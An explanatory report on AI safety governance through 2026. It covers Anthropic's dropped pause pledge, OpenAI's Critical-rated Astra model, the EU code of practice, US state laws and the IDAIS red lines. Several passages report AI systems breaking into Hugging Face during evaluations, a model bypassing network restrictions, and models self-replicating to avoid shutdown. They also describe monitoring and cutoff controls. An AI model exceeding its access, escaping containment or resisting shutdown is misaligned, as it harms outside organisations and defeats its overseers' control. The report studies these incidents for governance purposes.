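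Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would at least have attracted scrutiny. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

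They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without such safeguards. They concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep.

That is a reasonable defence of the decision in 2026, but a poor defence of how Anthropic had earlier presented the pledge. The escape clause was in a footnote, and many people understood the promise as binding. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it, requiring only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version dropped the pledge, less than two and a half years after Anthropic made it.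 When NIH replaced the biologists' voluntary rules in 1976, it predicted that compliance would decline with time. Anthropic did not break its rule, but loosened it as compliance became harder.

The thresholds have also moved. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced this with a much higher threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, further updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some revisions were surely sensible, because nobody knew in 2023 what 2026's models would be like. But when a company moves a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or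 has become less willing to keep its commitment.

Critics were still raising the lost pledge in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed it among his complaints about Anthropic, along with the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively.

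### OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

A few weeks later, OpenAI had to decide what to do about GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. The April 2025 framework was still in force. OpenAI described its decisions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*, all published in 2026.

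| Date | What OpenAI announced or did | What the 2025 framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and was pausing Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI expected to reach it |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise the framework | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model |
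| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| 1 September | Declared Astra its first Critical model, and its safeguards sufficient for release | The same standard before release |

The instruction to "halt further development" is the main test of whether OpenAI followed its own framework. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and by 18 August some training and testing already met the new security rules and had continued. The 2025 framework contained detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning that update.

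In OpenAI's defense, it did specify stronger safeguards in August, including tighter isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. The framework did not require OpenAI to add those safeguards to the framework itself, and OpenAI had expected, but had not promised, to update it. OpenAI also did not formally decide that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

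Both readings are defensible, even though the sentence looked like a clear requirement. The framework did not list the Critical safeguards in advance, so OpenAI was setting the standard while trying to meet it, and an outsider could not have recognised a breach.

The framework still seems to have changed what developers did. The measures of 7 August are better evidence of this than the two-week pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face and which OpenAI might have ordered anyway. Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, it paused Astra work that did not meet the new rules and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, not just its training and testing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay. These are the company's own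 claims, but it had little to gain from announcing that its flagship model was late.

The evidence that Astra was safe to release is harder to judge. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older model, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

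Those are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, and a model that recognised the trap might have behaved better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI partly dealt with this uncertainty by giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In November it similarly released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it also rated Critical, to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

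In August OpenAI, whose framework still contained an instruction to halt, slowed down. Anthropic, which had removed its pledge to stop, said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This contrast is weak evidence that written promises to stop matter, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had just had the more serious incident, and it had a model at its highest threshold. Events in the autumn weakened the comparison further.

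### More pauses and a new accord

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI bypassed the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

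The incident came less than two months after OpenAI had begun tightening its research systems, so the new controls were not good enough. OpenAI did more than it had to in response, stopping other runs as well as the one that had gone wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access and to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

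On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it is not legally enforceable. Outsiders could check whether a company had appointed an auditor, whereas they could not check some of the promises made in 2023. But each company decides how much of its auditor's findings to publish, and it faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor's advice. Calvin complained that Anthropic had responded to the accord by saying "you can't do safety from second place". The company had used the same reasoning when it decided to drop its pledge.

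Outside scrutiny did increase in November, when OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This goes further than the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI would bring in third parties if it judged that a model needed deeper testing and if suitable testers were available. The arrangement also addresses the main weakness of Wang and colleagues' scores, which rested on what companies chose to disclose. But the assessors still depend on OpenAI for access.

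At the end of November Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model, from November to January, and transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when the leading American companies were often only a few months apart.

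No pledge required Anthropic to wait, so a company can evidently slow down without one. In February it had argued that a careful developer who paused alone would fall behind, and it was now accepting a small part of that disadvantage. But the six-week wait was much shorter than the open-ended pause its old policy had implied. Because Anthropic had not said beforehand what would make it delay, nobody outside the company could have objected if it had started training in November.

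Amodei did not present the delay as a substitute for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation, which Mathur summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. If regulators judged the risks unacceptable, they could block the training as well as the release.

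## Government rules for advanced AI and who drafted them

By the time Amodei set out his principles for legislation, governments had asked AI researchers to help write rules. The European Union relied on them most. It passed a law setting requirements for AI companies, then appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to spell out how to meet them. In California, the governor asked academics for advice, and the legislature turned part of it into law. Nobody with the power to make laws had asked for the UK Principles of Robotics or the Asilomar AI Principles.

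### The EU's duties and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of tasks) to document those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from thieves and hackers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

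The Act leaves many details of these duties open. It requires companies to evaluate their models, for example, but does not list the tests. The legislators therefore provided for a code of practice, which details one accepted way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus on whether they followed the code. Companies that don't sign go without the legal certainty that signing provides, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

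In 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes some of their colleagues, including Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded Britain's AI safety institute, and Markus Anderljung from GovAI, which had surveyed experts on company safety practices in 2023.

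More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts who chaired the drafting did not need all of them to agree, and could keep a sentence that a company disliked as long as the Commission and the member states approved the final text. At Asilomar in 2017, objections from about a dozen participants could block any sentence.

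### How the drafts changed

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after the Commission missed its May target.

The March draft of the code had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the most advanced models. The final code has 12, ten of them in the safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The smaller number does not necessarily mean that the chairs weakened the code, because drafters can merge two commitments without losing anything.

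The chairs also removed the key performance indicators, which measured whether a company had met a commitment. They explained in the March draft (European Commission, 2025) that they had strengthened the duty to report instead. Regulators would therefore receive more information from each company but have fewer fixed standards to compare it with.

Civil society groups objected most to a change in the list of risks. The December draft had included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess. In March the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.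 It partly reverses the March change by also requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether a particular risk is serious enough to count.

Companies complained that the code was too demanding, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. The drafts do not show whose comments led to which change, and the chairs wrote only that they had made difficult trade-offs. The privacy association IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Her description would have worried the campaigners, but she had reason to emphasise these points because she was trying to persuade companies to sign.

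Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the EU's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer appears on the list, but the AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether it signed or not.

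### From the Act to a company's incident report

The experts added to the duty to report incidents. Article 55 requires companies to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", but lawyers could easily disagree about how long that is and which information is relevant.

The experts replaced the phrase with deadlines, which appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The deadlines run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

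| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

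If a company learns on a Monday that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital's servers, it must send a report by Saturday to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must give the dates of the break-in and describe the harm, the victims, and the chain of events. It must also identify the model, describe the evidence that the model was involved, and explain what the company has done and what it thinks the authorities should do.

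The company then has to investigate why the model did it. Its analysis must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

An outsider could check this requirement. For instance, if Hugging Face knew when it had told OpenAI about an attack, the AI Office could compare that date with the date of OpenAI's report.

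The incident reports have been less useful than one would expect from the deadlines. In November 2026 Virkkunen told journalists that companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

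Part of the problem is that each deadline applies to one incident, so a company can file every report on time while officials still have to work out the total. Virkkunen gave a more worrying explanation, that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not cover incidents it never notices. The drafters tried to reduce this problem by telling companies to search police reports, news stories and social media for signs that their models were involved.

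### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models and block access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company can be fined solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

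The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions, and that the Commission may use its formal powers when these are not enough.

The AI Office began using them within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told TVN24 that it had questioned roughly ten companies on safety and roughly twenty on copyright, including some in China (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and how companies monitor models after release.

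OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It does not seem to have fined anyone or taken a model off the market under these rules.

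Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

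The official's interpretation makes sense for victims, who suffer the same damage whether or not the company was running a test. But it means the law applies only after the company's containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would cover decisions the company made before the test.

The code does not settle the question. Its signatories promised to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, but the law firm Paul Weiss points out that the code is meant to help companies meet existing duties, not to create or extend any. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a company that ignored an incident during testing might still be complying with the law, even though it had broken its promise.

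The Commission also needs enough experts to understand the answers. When the chairs finished the code, they recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act overall. They thought the Commission should recruit as Britain's AI institute had, by offering higher pay and using headhunters to approach leading researchers. In 2026, before the powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, which would bring the safety staff to at most 78 of the recommended 100.

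Outside researchers fill part of the shortfall. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Its members include Bengio, who now advises on enforcing rules he helped write. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, previously ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which supported the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that escape control and AI systems that improve themselves. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had recommended.

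### NIST's voluntary framework

The United States has no comparable federal law. Congress told NIST, the national standards institute, to write an AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023 with contributions from more than 240 organisations. The framework divides risk management into four parts: assigning responsibility for risks, working out what could go wrong in the setting where a system will be used, measuring those risks, and dealing with the most important ones. It covers every kind of AI and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Companies can use it to organise their work, but there is no penalty for ignoring it, and an outsider could rarely say that a company had failed to follow it.

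### California's expert report and SB 53

California adopted its law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that did not. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a group to advise on what to do instead.

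Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the report's lead writers, was also working on the EU's code, where he and Oliver were responsible for the transparency chapter. The Californian experts published their final report in June 2025. They took no position on any bill, but the legislature cited their work in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 does |
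|---|---|
| Developers should disclose how they manage risks and test models | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Companies may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Governments should collect reports of harmful events | Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
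| Outsiders should check what companies claim | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Legislators should not rely on computing power alone to decide who is covered | The law applies above 10²⁶ operations of training, with extra duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue |

The legislature followed the experts closely on disclosure but much less on outside checks. The experts had argued that companies' own accounts were not enough, because companies choose their tests and decide what to say about them, as they still do under SB 53.

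SB 53 gives the published frameworks some legal force. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the developer changes the framework substantially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its pledge to pause, and a large developer that made a similar change in secret would now break California law.

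### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois's legislators based much of their text on California's and New York's laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only California's law was in force in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
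|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with audits above $500 million in revenue |
| What they publish | Safety framework and reports on new models | Safety framework and reports on new models | The same, plus the results of audits |
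| Who checks | The company itself, with the attorney general able to sue | The company itself, with a new state office and the attorney general | An independent auditor every year, with the attorney general able to sue |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main difference between the Illinois and New York laws is the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to employees who raise concerns, and send quarterly summaries to directors. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

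The state fines are small for companies of this size. The largest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, while the EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million. State attorneys general can embarrass a company by suing it, but the fine alone would not make one delay a profitable model. Private individuals cannot sue under the New York or Illinois laws, according to Wilson Sonsini, though employees in California can sue over retaliation.

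### Whether the rules just copy what companies already do

Critics complain that these rules mostly turn company practice into law. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before any legislature required them. Under the EU's code, companies use risk tiers based on what a model can do, and these tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds the companies already used. Each company also decides which level of risk is acceptable.

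Even in Illinois, auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This gives companies a reason to promise less, because one with a weak framework could pass every audit while one with an ambitious framework could fail.

Defenders can reply that existing practice is a sensible place to start. The biologists of 1975 took their lowest level of containment from ordinary clinical laboratories, and careless laboratories still had to change what they did. The EU's code similarly requires companies to keep up with the state of the art, so a company that falls behind its rivals has to improve.

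Rules also make a promise harder to withdraw. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it had already signed the EU's code, which lets a company go ahead with a model only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, which weakens the requirement, but it must give the AI Office a detailed justification and say what would make that justification fail. The office can also ask for more information.

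In a few places the drafters required companies to do much more than publish a framework. Companies must normally give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They usually cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. They must also send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. These provisions are the best answer to the critics, because they make regulators less dependent on a company's description of itself.

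### Whether they burden developers without proven benefit

Companies and their lawyers worry that the rules are costly and that nobody has shown they work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer may have to report the same incident to several authorities, with different deadlines and forms.

So far the laws overlap more than they conflict. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have in effect created a national standard. If Congress enacts its own requirements, Illinois will also treat developers that meet designated federal ones as compliant, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which suggests that the largest developers can afford to comply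 but is little evidence about whether smaller ones can.

The EU's chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A start-up could then face duties designed for OpenAI, even if its model was far behind the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other tests. The complaint about burdens on smaller companies is weak while the Commission sends safety questions to about ten companies, but it would become much stronger if the threshold stayed the same.

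The doubt about benefits is harder to answer. The rules did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations in 2026, although both companies had signed the code and SB 53 was in force. But the Commission had no enforcement powers at the time, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. OpenAI lost control of another model in September, after the Commission's powers had begun, though the AI Office had sent its first questions only four weeks earlier.

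Nobody has measured the costs carefully either, so neither side can show whether the rules are worthwhile. The clearest gain is that officials can now demand answers that companies used to give only voluntarily. The first Illinois audits, due from 2028, should give a government its first regular outside check on whether the largest developers follow their published safety rules.

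## Scientists' meetings on AI red lines since 2023

Since October 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have been trying to agree on limits on AI that both sides could accept. No single government's rules bind AI developers everywhere, and a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind a rival that does not. The scientists' meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), resemble the Asilomar conferences in that participants spend a few days together and then sign a statement, but they address most of the statement to governments.

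Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first dialogue, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

| Meeting | What the signatories mainly asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
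| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines, with national regulators and international audits to enforce them |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, and agreements between states on emergencies |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Red lines that outsiders can verify, testing before and after release, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and legal thresholds for delaying a release |

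A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should show or have. The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to define such lines, but proposed none. In Beijing, where Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying joined them, they named five but no longer mentioned shutting systems down. In Venice they added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Futurism complained that the Venice text was vague about the risks, though it referred readers to the ones listed in Beijing.

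The demand for safety funding became less precise. At Ditchley and again in Beijing, the signatories wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, which an auditor could check. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, instead called for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

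In London the scientists turned from AI escaping human control to people misusing it. Their full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected criminals and terrorists with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They never used the phrase "red line", and mentioned loss of control only as a later risk. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminals involved. The earlier statements about loss of control would have been a better warning of this.

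### The five red lines

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), begins with the rule that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule also covers creating new systems that are at least as capable. Evaluators can test copying directly by giving a model control of a computer and checking whether a second copy is running afterwards.

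*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two systems, one using Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had already crossed this line. Both could copy themselves to avoid being shut down. A follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), repeated the claim and acknowledged that earlier evaluators had not seen any system replicate itself. But Shanghai AI Lab tested recent models for seven dangers, including self-replication, and concluded in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed a red line.

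The Beijing signatories had not specified a test, so each team had to choose its own. Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the models that Pan and colleagues used, so copying one mostly means moving files. A model that a company keeps private would first have to steal its own weights. The two systems seem to have broken the rule as written, but this is weak evidence that an AI could escape from a company trying to contain it.

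Self-improvement is harder to judge because companies already use their models to help build the next ones. The signatories did not say how much human assistance is required.

The red line on power seeking is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". An agent that gives itself administrator rights leaves a record, but an inspector would still have to decide whether the increase was undue. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. Most people would call that undue, but the agents were apparently trying to get a better test score, and the signatories did not say whether power gained for such a limited purpose counts.

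Another red line is that AI should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can measure this by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing their work, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantial help with planning virology experiments. They added that by mid-2025 it could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. A good plan is only one part of making a weapon, and the signatories did not declare that any system had crossed the line.

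The evidence of a breach is strongest for cyberattacks. The Beijing signatories said that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab found that no model it tested had reached even the early-warning level for cyberattacks. Little more than a year later, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, which covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. Such a model could surely cause serious losses, so OpenAI's assessment implies that Astra crossed the Beijing line. OpenAI, which had never agreed to that line, added safeguards and released the model.

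The last red line is that no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four. Evaluators can catch clumsy deception, but a system that deceived them well would pass their tests. In Shanghai the signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai statement is the closest the signatories have come to announcing a breach, although a system can undermine safety efforts some of the time without consistently misleading people.

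### Who would act on a breach

The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Under their proposal, governments would register the largest models and training runs. Companies would have access to world markets only if an international audit found that their country's rules met global standards.

No such audit exists. The European Commission can block a model from the EU market, but under the EU's code each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

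The shutdown proposed at Ditchley would not have worked in the case Pan and colleagues reported, because no government could find and delete every downloaded copy of Llama or Qwen. Rules for models that anyone can download have to apply before release, so the London signatories thought delays were particularly important for such models.

An agreement between rival states would also need a way to catch cheating. The Venice signatories suggested audits, software that records what a developer does, and mechanisms built into AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, found that researchers had proposed many such methods but had not worked out how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to detect secret violations but does not cover how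 to respond to them.

Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can settle which capabilities to test and what evidence to require, but that politics will still affect where the red lines go. That is true, but scientists can propose a number for politicians to accept or change, as the biologists of 1975 did with their ten-litre limit on hazardous cultures. The Beijing signatories could have suggested what sum counts as "serious financial losses".

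### A research agenda and an employees' letter

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought scientists together for the less contentious purpose of setting priorities for AI safety research. The meeting produced a list called the Singapore Consensus, and a second meeting in May 2026 produced a new edition. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the aim is to attract enough public and private money for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400 per cent in a year.

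The contributors included people from Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute, as well as Xudong Pan, who had reported the self-replication results. The list may help a funder choose projects, but it sets no rules that anyone could break. As with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research agenda, a company can support every item without giving up a product.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August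 it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That was much easier for companies to endorse than the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2023. OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

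"Pacing the Frontier" is less precise than the Beijing red lines, because it doesn't name any danger that should trigger a slowdown. But some of its signatories could slow a project themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work later that year, though the summer's break-ins explain OpenAI's pauses better than the letter does.

### Trust between rivals and power over projects

Supporters of the dialogues compare them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes this comparison, although Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. Supporters hope that scientists who trust one another can agree on terms and technical facts before diplomats need them. The dialogues have at least continued through a period of growing tension between the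 United States and China, and Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements.

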